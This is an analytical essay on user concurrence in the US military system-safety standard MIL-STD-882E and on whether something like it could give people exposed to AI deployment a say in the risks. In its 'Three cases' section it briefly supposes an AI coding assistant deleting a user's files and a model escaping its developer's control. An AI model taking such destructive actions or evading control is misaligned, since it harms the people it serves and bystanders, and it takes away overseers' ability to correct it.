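# User concurrence in MIL-STD-882E and consent from people exposed to AI risk

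## What MIL-STD-882E requires before a serious or high risk is accepted

MIL-STD-882E is the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, the branch of engineering that looks for ways a system could hurt people and deals with them as early in the design as possible. The first edition dates from 1969. The department published this edition in May 2012 and amended it in September 2023. It applies to aircraft, explosives, vehicles, infrastructure and software, from design to disposal, and program offices write it into their contracts with industry.

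Most of MIL-STD-882E is about method, but one sentence requires a representative of the people who will use the system to agree formally before an official accepts a risk in either of the two highest classes, serious and high. This agreement is called concurrence.

User concurrence is relevant beyond weapons because it is common for one organisation to decide to run a risk that other people bear. A company that deploys a powerful AI model is in much the same position as a weapons program, except that the people exposed include many who never use the product. Whether anything like concurrence could work for AI depends a good deal on the details of the military rule.

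### From a hazard to a risk level

MIL-STD-882E, formally titled *System Safety* (Department of Defense, 2012), sets out a process of eight elements. The program manager (the government official in charge of developing the system) and the contractor first write down how they will handle safety. They identify hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to death, injury, illness, or damage to property or the environment, and rate the risk of each one. They list possible remedies, apply the ones they choose, and check that those work. An official then accepts whatever risk remains, and the program continues to manage it for as long as the system exists. The government and the contractor both have access to the hazard tracking system, a log that records each hazard and the decision to accept its risk.

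MIL-STD-882E sets an order of preference for reducing risk. The first choice is to design the hazard out, followed by changing the design to make an accident less likely or less severe, adding engineered safety features, and adding warning devices. Signs, training and protective equipment come last, and programs should avoid relying on them alone where an accident could kill or permanently disable someone. Programs apply this order within limits of cost, schedule and performance, so users are asked to agree to the risk that remains after the program has done as much as it judged feasible and affordable.

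The rating combines probability with severity, which has four categories. Catastrophic covers death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more. Critical covers permanent partial disability, injury or illness that could put at least three people in hospital, reversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $1 million but less than $10 million. Marginal starts at one lost working day or a loss of $100,000, and Negligible covers anything less. A hazard that could kill one mechanic is therefore in the same category as one that could kill a thousand people. That simplification is tolerable for a truck but poor for anything whose accidents can spread.

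The 2012 edition has six probability levels, defined mainly in words. The previous edition, the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000), or MIL-STD-882D, also gave its suggested levels numbers for the chance of an accident over the life of one item. Frequent meant more than one in ten, Probable between one in ten and one in a hundred, Occasional between one in a hundred and one in a thousand, Remote between one in a thousand and one in a million, and Improbable less than one in a million. Remote was therefore a very wide band, covering a thousandfold range. Walker (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, an overview of the rewrite, reports that the drafters removed the numbers from the main table and kept a set of them as examples in an appendix, though the main text still gives the one-in-a-million threshold for Improbable. The sixth level, Eliminated, applies only when the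 hazard no longer exists, so it cannot be reached through training or protective equipment.

A matrix then turns each pair of ratings into a risk level:

| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
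| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Nine of the twenty combinations come out as Serious or High, and those nine trigger concurrence.

The military services can formally approve a different risk matrix if it derives from the one in the standard. Whoever controls the matrix therefore has a lot of control over when users get a say. At the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, a test centre, the U.S. Air Force uses a local matrix in which a risk that the standard rates Serious counts as Medium. A group or division commander there can approve that risk without coordinating with anyone outside the complex.

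### Who accepts, and who has to agree first

Under paragraph 4.3.7 of the standard, the appropriate authority must accept the risk before people, equipment or the environment are exposed to a known hazard. The user representative takes part in this process throughout the life of the system and "shall provide formal concurrence before all Serious and High risk acceptance decisions". The representative also takes part when the risk is Medium or Low, but those risks can be accepted without its agreement.

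The 2012 text does not name the officials who accept risks. Department of Defense Instruction 5000.02, the department's rulebook for developing and buying systems, designates them, and it prevails over the standard if the two conflict. *ESOH Risk Management for Fielded Systems* (Forbes, 2015), an Air Force headquarters briefing on environment, safety and occupational health (ESOH), quotes the version in force that year. In that version, the component acquisition executive, who is the senior acquisition official of a military service or defense agency, accepts High risks. A program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs, accepts Serious risks, and the program manager accepts Medium and Low risks.

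The authority can still decide against a risk after the user concurs, as Gill (2012) notes in *MIL-STD-882E*, a conference talk on the acceptance rules. Gill calls concurrence a recommendation. I think that word understates its role, because under the policy Gill quotes on an earlier slide, the authority cannot accept the risk without the user's concurrence.

An acceptance covers one configuration of the system under one set of operating conditions. A prototype sent to a test range without its final safety features therefore needs its own acceptance, and its own concurrence if the risk is Serious or High, even if the finished product will be safer. If a risk proves worse than estimated after the system is fielded, the process starts again. However, the Air Force allows an interim acceptance, typically for several days, when a High risk is discovered in a system already in use.

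### Who the user representative is

Paragraph 3.2.49 defines the user representative according to the type of event. A fielding event places a system in operational use with units. Forbes's examples are a system reaching its initial and its full operating capability. For fielding events, the representative is a command or agency formally designated to speak for one or more groups of users. The designation comes from the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), the process by which the armed forces settled what equipment they needed.

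Non-fielding events include development tests, operational trials and, on Forbes's list, air shows. For these events, the representative doesn't need to be designated and is whichever command or agency is "responsible for the personnel, equipment, and environment exposed to the risk". This half of the definition is more interesting for anyone who wants to borrow it, because it identifies the representative by who and what is exposed to the risk, rather than by a place in the requirements process as the fielding half does.

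The user representative must always be a peer of the official accepting the risk. Forbes explains that a general officer's peer is another general officer or a member of the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of the civil service. For a High risk on an Air Force system, which the acquisition executive accepts, the representative is the commander of the lead command, which represents the units flying the system. Gill adds that when several services share a program, a representative from each must concur.

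The standard does not define "user" as a standalone term. *Overview of Draft MIL-STD-882D w/CHANGE 1* (Smith and Forbes, 2009) lists "user" among the new or updated definitions in an earlier draft, but the 2012 text omits that definition. Forbes takes the term to mean operators and maintainers.

### A worked case

In an invented example, an army has 2,000 armoured vehicles, each with a fuel line that runs close to the exhaust. A leak could start a fire and kill a crew member, so the severity is Catastrophic regardless of its probability. The example uses the numerical probability bands published in 2000.

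| Chance of a fatal fire over one vehicle's life | Expected fatal fires in the fleet | Probability level | Risk level | Who accepts | Who must concur first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 10 | Occasional | High | Component acquisition executive | User representative of equal rank |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 | Remote | Serious | Program executive officer | User representative of equal rank |
| 1 in 2,000,000 | 0.001 | Improbable | Medium | Program manager | Nobody |

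Suppose the vehicles start in the top row. The engineers reroute the fuel line, which lowers the hazard's probability to Remote, and two less senior people now sign. If the engineers then add a shield and rate the hazard Improbable, the program manager can accept it alone. The accident would be just as deadly as before, but because of an estimate, the users would no longer have the power to withhold agreement. Disputes over concurrence can therefore become disputes over whether a probability is Remote or Improbable, and for a new kind of system there may be very little data to settle them.

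The rating can also depend on fleet size. With two million vehicles, the same 1 in 2,000,000 chance for each gives one expected death. The standard describes Improbable separately for a single item and for a fleet, and the fleet description, "Unlikely to occur, but possible", poorly fits a fleet that will probably have a fatal fire. Two programs could reach different risk levels for the same hazard if one rates the single vehicle and the other rates the fleet, and only one of them would need the users' agreement.

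### How users got a signature

MIL-STD-882D, issued in 2000, gave users a role in risk acceptance but did not require their signature. It required programs to reduce risk until the appropriate authority found it acceptable, with acceptability "as defined by the system user or customer". It also required that authority to include the user in its review of the risk. A non-binding appendix included guidance that program management must consult the using organisation before acceptance and should document the agreement between the user and the authority.

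Smith and Forbes describe the next few years as a period in which system safety and the standard both atrophied. That changed with a May 2003 memorandum from the Secretary of Defense on reducing preventable accidents, which led to a safety council and a set of task forces, one of them for acquisition. By October 2006 the department had a draft policy on risk acceptance. *Acquisition Environment, Safety, and Occupational Health (ESOH)* (Huheey, 2006), a briefing by the official who led on the subject, lists formal concurrence by the user representative for every Serious and High risk as part of the draft. Huheey presents the draft as a clarification of existing requirements. Compared with the 2000 text, the concurrence requirement looks more like a new power, since a duty to include or consult someone doesn't change who decides.

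Smith and Forbes report that a memorandum of 7 March 2007 made concurrence mandatory. The December 2008 edition of Instruction 5000.02 incorporated the requirement. Gill quotes the paragraph, and its sentence on concurrence is almost identical to the one in the 2012 standard. The standard added a binding definition of the user representative, which its predecessor lacked. Walker reports that each service had one vote in the final rewrite and that every change required a unanimous vote.

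The standard does not explain why users should have this power. Forbes does in the 2015 briefing, saying that the rule lets operators and maintainers prevent acceptance of a risk they find unacceptable, and that this is necessary because they, unlike the acquisition chain, will be exposed to it. Forbes gave this explanation after the standard was issued, but had presented the draft revision in 2009. The explanation also fits the standard's job descriptions, which make the program manager responsible for cost, schedule and performance. A program manager therefore has reasons to call a risk acceptable that are unrelated to how the crew would see it.

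### The edition now in force

In June 2026, GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) still showed the September 2023 amendment as the most current edition, with no revision F. The department has been considering a revision F for some time. A joint working group first looked for a civilian standard to replace MIL-STD-882E. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, reports that the group identified 31 candidates, thought one of them viable, and then rejected it too, partly because it did not require approval before people were exposed. Hales's list of the group's ten essential criteria includes formal risk acceptance but not user concurrence. According to DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, the group's technical team had found 62 gaps in the existing standard by October 2024, and a revision F still depended on a decision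 to keep that standard.

Change 1 refers to the 5000 series of instructions in general for the officials who accept risk, where the 2012 text cited 5000.02. In 2025 the department reportedly abolished JCIDS and began to replace program executive officers with portfolio acquisition executives. Replacing the officers looks manageable, since the new executives can take over their authority to accept risk. But without JCIDS, the definition of user representative for fielding events relies on a designation that no current process provides. Commands that already have the designation can presumably continue in the role, but a new program would need some other way to establish who represents its users. The definition for non-fielding events is unaffected, because it relies on responsibility for the people exposed, which does not depend on any particular procedure.

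### Where the public stands

The standard requires programs to consider possible effects on the public when they identify hazards, and it classes a civilian's death as Catastrophic, just like a soldier's. A danger to people living near a test range can therefore raise a risk to High and trigger the whole procedure. However, the user representative is the one who concurs. For a fielding event, that is a command speaking for users. For a test, it is the command responsible for the exposed personnel, equipment and environment, and "personnel" does not naturally describe people who live nearby. The same problem arises with the air show on Forbes's list, where most of the people near the runway are spectators. These neighbours and spectators are third parties, meaning people who are exposed to a risk but do not build, buy or use the system. They have no representative of their own under the definition.

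Change 1 was meant to bring civilians into the standard, but it appears not to have given anyone the power to concur on their behalf. It followed from a 2022 action plan on civilian harm, which called for safety reviews of future weapons to cover features such as a way to abort after launch or to reduce the explosive yield. According to Hales, the foreword now mentions mitigating the risk of civilian harm, the standard now defines civilian harm, and requirements on the subject have joined the list of examples that programs must identify and pass on to their contractors. DeLuca and Vega (2024) describe the same three changes in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*. Neither account mentions any edit to the user representative or the concurrence rule.

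The new definition is also narrower than its name suggests, because it centres on death, injury and damage to civilian objects from military operations during hostilities. A family living under a prototype's flight path is outside that core and is covered only by the older, more general duty to consider the public.

### Acceptable to whom

MIL-STD-882E, issued in 2012, defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation". It drops the 2000 version's parenthesis about the user or customer. Users thus lost a say in what "acceptable" means at about the time they gained a formal concurrence role, which is surely worth more.

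ISO/IEC Guide 51, which the international standards bodies issue for people who draft safety standards, instead defines tolerable risk as the level accepted in a given context based on the current values of society. An official could be willing to take a risk that exceeds this level.

The military definition has the practical advantage that one can check whether it has been met, because a named official accepts the risk and the log records the decision and its date. A definition based on the values of society has no such signed record, and a developer can usually find a reading of those values that suits it. But a definition that rests on one official's willingness to accept a risk cannot show that the official was wrong to accept it. User concurrence fills part of this gap by requiring a second official of equal rank, who is answerable for the people in the vehicle, to be willing too. For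 third parties, the first official's willingness is still the only test, within whatever limits other law sets.

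## What user concurrence can and cannot stop in military practice

What happens to the equipment when a user representative refuses to concur depends mostly on whether it is already in service.

A user representative's refusal is close to a veto while a system is still in development. Forbes (2014), in *ESOH Risk Assessment and Acceptance*, explained that if either the acceptance authority or the user representative finds a risk unacceptable, the test or fielding should not go ahead until the program has lowered the risk and someone has formally accepted it. However, the commander responsible for the event can take on the risk as an operational one if the mission is too important to wait.

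The department moved the decision to this early point because accepting risk late had led to deaths. Until 2007, officials accepted only "residual" risk, the risk left after all the planned remedies were in place, usually just before or just after fielding. In the meantime, aircraft flew tests without all their planned safety measures, and in combat, troops drove vehicles that were still being modified to reduce a High risk of rollover. Both practices led to fatal accidents. Forbes adds that by the time senior managers saw a risk, they had few options other than to accept it. A user representative consulted that late would have had just as few options.

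### When the fleet is already flying

Suppose engineers discover a High risk in an aircraft that crews fly every day. The crews are now exposed to a known hazard that nobody has accepted, and the department's rule, read literally, requires either an instant acceptance or a grounded fleet. The Air Force published a policy for this situation on 18 September 2015, and Forbes described its steps the following month:

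1. Within 24 hours, the program manager notifies the component acquisition executive and the commander of the lead command, who is the user representative.
2. The notice automatically creates an interim acceptance unless either of them objects. The program manager decides how long it lasts, typically several days.
3. During that time, the program manager informs the units using the aircraft, looks for changes in procedure that could reduce the risk a little, and sends the two officials a fuller assessment.
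4. Before the interim period ends, the program manager asks them to accept the risk for a longer period, during which the program works out whether a physical change to the aircraft could lower the risk, and how to fund and schedule it.
5. Before that second period ends, the program manager reports back and can ask for an extension. If nothing more can reduce the risk, the extension covers the rest of the system's life.

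The program manager can also recommend a temporary grounding in the first notice. The acquisition executive then has 24 hours to tell every command that flies the aircraft whether he or she supports the recommendation. There are three possible results:

| Acquisition executive | User representative | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to accept | Concurs | The executive accepts the risk and flying can continue |
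| Willing to accept | Refuses | No formal acceptance; each operating commander decides whether to fly |
| Unwilling, supports grounding | Either view | No formal acceptance; each operating commander decides whether to fly |

The user representative cannot ground a fleet, and neither can the program manager or the acquisition executive. Only the commander of an operational command can ground aircraft, and only those under that command. One command could ground its share of a fleet while another kept flying aircraft with the same fault.

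This is weaker than the requirement Forbes described in 2014 slides, that the Air Force "would have to ground the system" if the two officials did not agree to accept the risk. The U.S. Air Force (2017) incorporated earlier guidance on risk decisions into its main acquisition instruction, so the 2015 procedure probably lasted beyond its first year.

A refusal still has some force because it leaves the program without a signed acceptance, and a commander who wants to keep flying has to take responsibility for a risk that a senior colleague has just rejected. But Gill observes that operating commanders generally find grounding unacceptable because of their missions. Gill also treats the operating side's own risk decision on a fielded system as, in effect, the user's concurrence or refusal. If so, a commander who decides to keep flying has concurred. The 2015 policy is better for the crews because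 it separates the two decisions, so the lead command can object even when another command wants to fly.

### When silence counts as agreement

The interim acceptance reverses the normal default, because a few days of acceptance need only the absence of an objection.

There are decent reasons for this default. The fleet was already flying with the fault before anyone noticed it, and the opposite default would ground hundreds of aircraft whenever a general was slow to answer. Silence is also some evidence of agreement, because a named commander has received a direct notice and can stop the interim acceptance by objecting within a short time limit. Without those conditions, silence would show only that nobody had replied. A fuller request follows within days.

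The policy still has two weaknesses. The program manager, who is responsible for cost and schedule, chooses how long the interim period lasts. Informing the units is also one of the tasks for that period, so crews may fly for a while unaware of a hazard that two senior officials know about.

### Local rules and fewer signatures

Local rules can remove the outside check, even for High risks. Arnold Engineering Development Complex's *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026), the supplement behind that test centre's local risk matrix, lets the complex's commander approve High risks without first coordinating with anyone outside. Two higher safety offices receive notice within five working days after the acceptance, too late to prevent it.

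This does not necessarily violate the standard, because the command responsible for the people exposed at a test centre may well be the centre itself. But the same commander could then be responsible for getting the tests done, accepting the risk and representing the workers. The supplement does require people who take part in a task to help assess its hazards and choose the controls, but this gives exposed workers no power to block the decision. The tailoring is also stricter than the standard in at least one respect, since the complex treats a Serious software risk as High.

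Other parts of the Air Force involve more people. Under the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *The US Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2023), proposals to accept High risks go to organisations outside the center for coordination before the decision. The center also keeps a database that shows higher safety offices the High and Serious risks that officials have accepted. A program manager there can raise a risk above its level in the matrix, for example from Medium to Serious, which can give users a say they would not otherwise have had.

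More recently the Air Force has reduced the number of acceptances. In a memorandum attached to the Department of the Air Force's *Airworthiness* (2024), the service's acquisition chief replaced a series of acquisition-chain acceptances during testing with a single one before first flight. After that, the test organisation's own chain of command handles the risks of testing. According to an accompanying paper, the program's continuing safety assessments should "inform, rather than interrupt" the tests. The paper credits a related change with a 77% improvement in one trainer aircraft program's software update time. The time saved is valuable, but concurrence is tied to acceptance, so with fewer acquisition-chain acceptances, a user representative from outside the test organisation has fewer chances to refuse.

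### The F-35 ejection seat

A user representative speaks for a whole group, but a risk may fall on only part of it. In the summer of 2015, the F-35 fighter program tested its ejection seat on a sled with two manikins weighing 103 and 136 pounds. According to *F-35 JSF*, the Pentagon test office's report for fiscal 2015, the seat failed the neck injury criteria with both manikins at 160 knots, a typical speed for take-off or landing. The program office and the services then barred pilots under 136 pounds from flying the aircraft.

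Pilots between 136 and 165 pounds kept flying. The program office rated the risk to them as Serious, based on a 23% probability of death and a 100% probability of neck extension, which causes some degree of injury.

The 23% is the chance of dying in a low-speed ejection, and such ejections are rare. The U.S. Air Force estimated one per 100,000 flight hours in *Air Force sets weight restrictions for F-35 pilots*. Multiplying the two figures gives 0.23 deaths per 100,000 hours flown by pilots in that weight range. The numerical bands that the Life Cycle Management Center published in 2023 would class this as Remote, and a Remote chance of death is a Serious risk. For the lightest pilots, the program estimated a 98% chance of dying in such an ejection. That gives 0.98 deaths per 100,000 hours, just below the threshold for High, the rating the program gave. The F-35 program may have used different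 bands, but its ratings look reasonable if the estimate of how often pilots eject is right.

It is less clear who agreed to the risk on the pilots' behalf. Roll Call's *F-35 Ejection Seats Could Endanger Many Pilots* (2015) cited an internal risk assessment from August 2015 that gave the program a choice between accepting the Serious risk and restricting more pilots by weight. On 14 September, Lt. Gen. Christopher Bogdan, the head of the program, signed a document stating a willingness to accept the risk and recommending that the US services and allied countries do the same. The Department of Defense test office reported that the services accepted the risk, but that the basis for the decision was "unknown". The US Air Force attributed its acceptance to a recommendation from its airworthiness authorities, who judge whether an aircraft is safe to fly, and did not mention a user representative.

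The services agreed, but the public record does not show who concurred for the pilots or whether they did so before the program accepted the risk. If a representative did sign, they did so for pilots with very different levels of exposure. Roll Call reports that 27% of officers were in the affected weight range and that experts expected women to be disproportionately at risk. The program had also assumed that tests with a 136-pound manikin were valid for pilots of up to 165 pounds, and some officials worried that nobody had tested heavier manikins with the new helmet.

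The services also wanted the aircraft soon. In the statement announcing the weight restriction, the Air Force's chief of staff said the service still expected the F-35 to reach initial operational capability in 2016. A user representative usually belongs to the organisation that asked for the equipment, so it opposes risk less firmly than the word "user" suggests. The Air Force said its leaders had acted to inform the pilots, which is different from asking whether they accepted the risk.

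Three years earlier, the same program had accepted another Serious risk so that pilot training could begin. Its early training aircraft lacked a device that automatically releases the parachute when a pilot lands in water, which can save an unconscious pilot. The program expected to finish qualifying the device by the end of 2012, but did not start delivering aircraft with it until 2015. Anyone who concurs with a temporary risk should ask what will happen if the fix is late.

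### The T-45 instructors

In 2017 a group of Navy instructor pilots themselves refused a risk in the T-45, the jet in which the Navy trains its fighter pilots. The jet's oxygen generator makes breathing gas from air taken off the engine, and crews had been reporting symptoms such as tingling and light-headedness. USNI News (2017) reports that the rate rose from 11.86 episodes per 100,000 flight hours in 2012 to 46.97 in 2016. The warning light did not always come on, and switching to bottled oxygen did not immediately relieve the symptoms.

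On 31 March 2017, after several serious episodes that month, instructors at three bases objected to flying. They raised the issue under the Navy's operational risk management guidelines, according to AIN's *U.S. Navy Pauses T-45 Operations Over Oxygen System Issue* (2017). The U.S. Navy's *CPF Comprehensive Review Report* found that roughly 40% of T-45 flights at those bases were canceled because of their concerns. Fox News' *More than 100 Navy instructor pilots are on strike* made the refusal public on 4 April. The next day Vice Adm. Mike Shoemaker, the commander of Naval Air Forces, grounded the T-45 for three days, and he extended the pause after visiting the pilots. In *T-45C Operational Pause Implemented* (2017), the U.S. Navy described the pause as a response to the pilots' concerns.

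The instructors' refusal changed the conditions under which the Navy flew the aircraft. When flights resumed in mid-April, crews wore modified masks that bypassed the oxygen generator, and they had to keep the cabin altitude below 10,000 feet. Students did not return to normal training flights until August. By then the Navy was fitting the aircraft with water separators and better oxygen monitors, and crews were carrying devices to capture any contaminant. Shoemaker told the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine, Proceedings, that every other aircraft in the fleet with this kind of generator already had a way to remove moisture from the air. The pause also left the Navy about 150 newly trained aviators short.

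The instructors deserve only part of the credit for what followed. The Navy had been investigating such episodes in its jets since 2010, Congress had ordered an independent review in December 2016, and the T-45s already had new filter material. The Navy later ruled out the suspected cause, contamination of the oxygen supply, according to USNI News' *Navy Rules Out Contamination as Physiological Episodes Cause* (2019). *Navy Sees Enormous Decrease in Hypoxia-Like Events in its Fighters and Trainers* (2020) reports that its investigators never found a single cause. By June 2020 the rate of episodes in the T-45 had fallen by 96% since 2017, according to a USNI News report summarised by Golden Triangle Region (2020). That followed three years of work that cost $50 million and produced 567 recommendations.

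The instructors did stop normal flying while the Navy looked for an answer. They could correctly judge that the aircraft was too dangerous to fly as it was without knowing the cause.

Poor communication had made the dispute worse. Shoemaker said that the instructors were not fully informed of what the Navy was doing, and that the instructors' emails about new episodes travelled faster than official reports. Fox News reported that a senior pilot showed photographs of a faulty oxygen system at one meeting. The photographs had supposedly been sent to the Navy's engineers, but the engineers said they had never received them. A user representative who relied on those official channels would also have had incomplete information.

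### Five conditions for effective concurrence

The wording of the standard and these cases suggest five conditions that concurrence must meet to be a real check:

1. The person who concurs speaks for the people exposed. The standard's definition for tests is built around this. The F-35 case suggests also asking whether some of those people face much more risk than others.
2. That person has the same rank as the official who accepts the risk. A captain would find it hard to refuse a general, whatever the rule allowed.
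3. That person is outside the developer's chain of command. Forbes's justification for the rule, that the acquisition chain does not bear the risk, fails if the same commander can fill both roles, as the Arnold supplement appears to permit.
4. That person learns about the risk before anyone is exposed to it, and in enough detail to judge it. The fatal accidents before 2007 are the strongest evidence for this condition.
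5. Without that person's agreement, the official cannot accept the risk. For a fleet in service this power is limited, because operating commanders can keep flying without a formal acceptance.

Interim acceptance relaxes the fifth condition for a few days by counting silence as agreement. None of the five conditions requires anyone to ask the exposed people themselves.

### What operators have besides a representative

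Military operators can manage without being asked partly because they have other protections. They usually know something about the hazard. The T-45 instructors knew the symptoms and heard about new episodes from one another, often within hours. Training also helps operators survive when something goes wrong. Navy pilots practise in simulators with a device that reduces their oxygen, so they can recognise the effects early. Operators are paid for the work, with extra pay for flying, and the government provides medical care and disability compensation if they are hurt.

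Operators also share the goal for which they take the risk. A fighter pilot has reasons to want a new aircraft soon, even with a flawed seat, because flying an older one in combat may be more dangerous. This shared goal makes it more plausible that a commander can weigh the risk on the pilot's behalf, but it can also make both of them too tolerant of the risk.

Finally, some operators can refuse to use a system. We Are The Mighty's *Navy grounds T-45 Goshawk fleet after pilot protests* reports that more than 100 instructors formally declared that they felt unsafe to fly. But some operators have more power to refuse than others. The instructors were experienced officers whom the Navy could not quickly replace, and even they needed an admiral to ground the fleet. Their students relied on the same oxygen system, had much less influence, and benefited from the instructors' refusal.

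A family living near the runway may not know about the hazard, has no training for it, receives no pay and cannot ground the aircraft. Bystanders to an AI deployment are often in a similar position. A representative would have to do much more for them than a lead command does for its pilots, because they have few other protections.

### Do soldiers consent?

One objection to using the military rule as a model is that soldiers do not consent to these risks either. They follow orders, and disobeying a lawful order is a crime under military law. American service members volunteer knowing that service is dangerous, but a pilot who joined in 2005 did not agree to a specific risk of neck injury that engineers measured in 2015, and could not simply resign on learning of it.

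The objection is correct, and user concurrence does not resolve it. A general's signature does not amount to the pilot's consent, and the rule does not prevent a user representative from concurring with a risk that every pilot in the fleet would reject.

Concurrence is useful even when the people at risk have not personally consented, because it prevents an office responsible for cost and schedule from deciding alone how much danger other people should face. Conscripts would need this check just as much as volunteers, and perhaps more, because they depend on someone else to refuse a risk for them.

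A commander can concur on behalf of pilots because the commander already has lawful authority to send them into danger and is responsible for their welfare. In a volunteer force, the pilots accepted that authority when they joined. The public has not enlisted and has no commander, so extending the rule to bystanders would require a representative whose authority comes from some other source.

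## Listing who is exposed when an AI system is deployed

Someone has to list the bystanders before anyone can choose a representative for them. An Air Force lead command knows which units fly an aircraft and roughly how many people maintain it, but an AI developer has no such list of the people its model could affect. The same model can write a shop's invoices and help a stranger break into a hospital, and the patients there may never have heard of the model.

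Deployment here means putting an AI model to use, whether inside the company that made it or with customers. An exposed party is anyone who could be harmed if the risk comes about, whether or not they use the system. At least six groups fit that description:

| Exposed party | Harm that can reach them | What they gain | What they know | Can they opt out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff | Damage to the company's own systems, plus every risk the public runs | Salary, often shares | The most, including unpublished test results | They can resign, but remain members of the public |
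| Business customers | Lost or leaked data, faulty work, claims from their own clients | Cheaper or faster work | Published test results, the contract, their own trials | Yes, at some cost |
| Individual users | Bad advice, lost files, unhealthy dependence | Help, often free | Warnings, terms of service, experience | Usually, unless a job or school requires the product |
| Third parties | Cyberattacks, fraud, weapons, accidents | Indirect benefits, such as better medicine | Very little, often only after the harm | No |
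| People in other countries | The same, with less chance of a remedy in court | Possibly less, if the product is not sold there | Even less | No; their government can block the product, but not an attack from abroad |
| Later generations | Lasting damage to institutions or the environment, or never being born | Possibly the most, if the technology goes well | Nothing | No |

One person can appear in several rows of a list of exposed parties. A nurse might use a chatbot at home, work for a hospital that buys AI software, and lose access to patient records in an attack aided by someone else's model. Accepting the chatbot's terms of service is not consent to the risk of that attack, so the list has to record each position a person is in.

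The staff are the closest match to military operators, since they know something about the hazard and are paid to work near it. Users are a less certain match. Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* alleges that the company marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks. If that is right, many people who appeared to choose the product lacked the information they needed to make a real choice. According to Action News Jax, the complaint also refers to two shootings. Anyone shot by a user is a third party who had no choice about being exposed to the risk.

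### Who decides, who gains and who bears the risk

Hermansson and Hansson (2007), in *A Three-Party Model Tool for Ethical Risk Analysis*, offer a way to examine such a list. They distinguish the people who decide on a risk, the people who benefit from it and the people exposed to it, and then ask seven questions about how the three relate:

1. How far do the exposed people benefit from the risk?
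2. Is the distribution of risks and benefits fair?
3. Could redistribution or compensation make it less unfair?
4. How far do the exposed people decide on the risk themselves?
5. Do they have all the relevant information?
6. Are there exposed people whom nobody can inform or include in the decision?
7. Does the decision-maker benefit from other people's exposure?

An ordinary comparison of total costs and benefits would leave out most of these. The three-party model is based on the moral distinction between exposing oneself to a risk and exposing someone else. Utilitarian theory, which judges an act by its overall consequences, does not make that distinction, as the encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* explains.

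The roles can overlap. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, turned the model into a procedure that first assigns the roles, then looks for combinations that are ethically problematic, and only then weighs risks and benefits for each person. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff has sorted risky situations by the same kind of overlap, which gives five types:

- One person decides, gains and bears the risk, like a climber.
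- One person decides for another, who both gains and bears the risk. A parent does this when choosing an operation for a child.
- The decision-maker bears the risk so that someone else can gain, as a rescuer does.
- The decision-maker gains while someone else bears the risk. A factory that pollutes a river is the usual example.
- Three different parties decide, gain and bear the risk, as when a regulator approves a runway that benefits an airline and endangers its neighbours.

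User concurrence adds a second decision-maker who represents the people bearing the risk, which matters most when the first decision-maker stands to gain.

### Three cases

Suppose a coding assistant deletes its user's files. The user chose the tool, gains from it and loses the files, so this resembles the climber's situation. But the developer also chose to release a tool that sometimes deletes files, and it earns money from that tool. The user's choice therefore counts only if the developer disclosed the problem. If it did, a public representative would add little, because the user can decline to use the tool. If the user is a clerk at a clinic and the files are patient records, the patients bear much of the loss without having been asked to accept the risk.

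In the second case, a model helps a stranger attack a hospital. The attacker decides to attack, but the developer, which gains from each subscription, has already decided how many strangers get access to the capability. The patients bear the risk, as the people downstream of the factory do. They have no say and no information, and some are unconscious or newborn. Nobody could consult them in advance, because nobody knows which hospital the attacker will pick. Compensation could cover the hospital's costs and some of the injuries, but not a death.

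The developer has a reply to the first of the seven questions. OpenAI (2026) argues that security teams need capable models to find weaknesses before attackers do. A hospital that uses such a model may be safer, so its patients would benefit too. But a small rural hospital may have neither the tool nor the staff to use it, and an average over all hospitals would hide that difference.

The third case is a model that escapes its developer's control. The developer decides whether to take this risk, and its investors and staff gain if the work succeeds. In the worst version, everyone is exposed, including people in other countries and people not yet born.

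Here the decision-makers run the risk too, unlike a factory owner who lives upstream of its pollution. That gives them a reason to be careful, but they may also have more to gain than the other people exposed. If an experiment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone, the company's founder and a farmer on another continent face the same chance of death. But the founder might become enormously rich, while the farmer might get a better weather forecast, so the founder could sensibly accept odds that the farmer would refuse.

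The seven questions do not produce a score or measure how large a risk is, so a developer could answer all of them badly about a risk too small to matter.

### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent attempt to quantify who is vulnerable. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. The survey covered 24 kinds of AI risk. Experts rated only the kinds they knew about, so each kind was rated by between 34 and 163 people.

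The experts gave both AI users and "affected stakeholders" a median vulnerability of 4 to 5 on a five-point scale for nearly all the risks. Affected stakeholders are members of the public, consumers, and employees subject to AI decisions, whether or not they use AI themselves. Developers typically scored 3 to 4, mostly because of lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputation.

The ratings for responsibility showed the opposite pattern. Developers of general-purpose models scored 4 to 5 for nearly all the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies scored the same for most of them. Affected stakeholders scored 2 to 3. One participant warned that giving them responsibility would misplace accountability, since they have no leverage over the risk.

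This is good evidence that experts see a gap between the people who bear AI risks and the people who control them. Saeri and colleagues point out that the gap exists in other industries too. Airline passengers rely on mandatory standards, enforcement and liability rather than inspecting engines themselves. For AI, such arrangements are new or missing. The low responsibility score does not weaken the case for giving the public a say, since a pilot's representative can also refuse a risk without having to fix the ejection seat.

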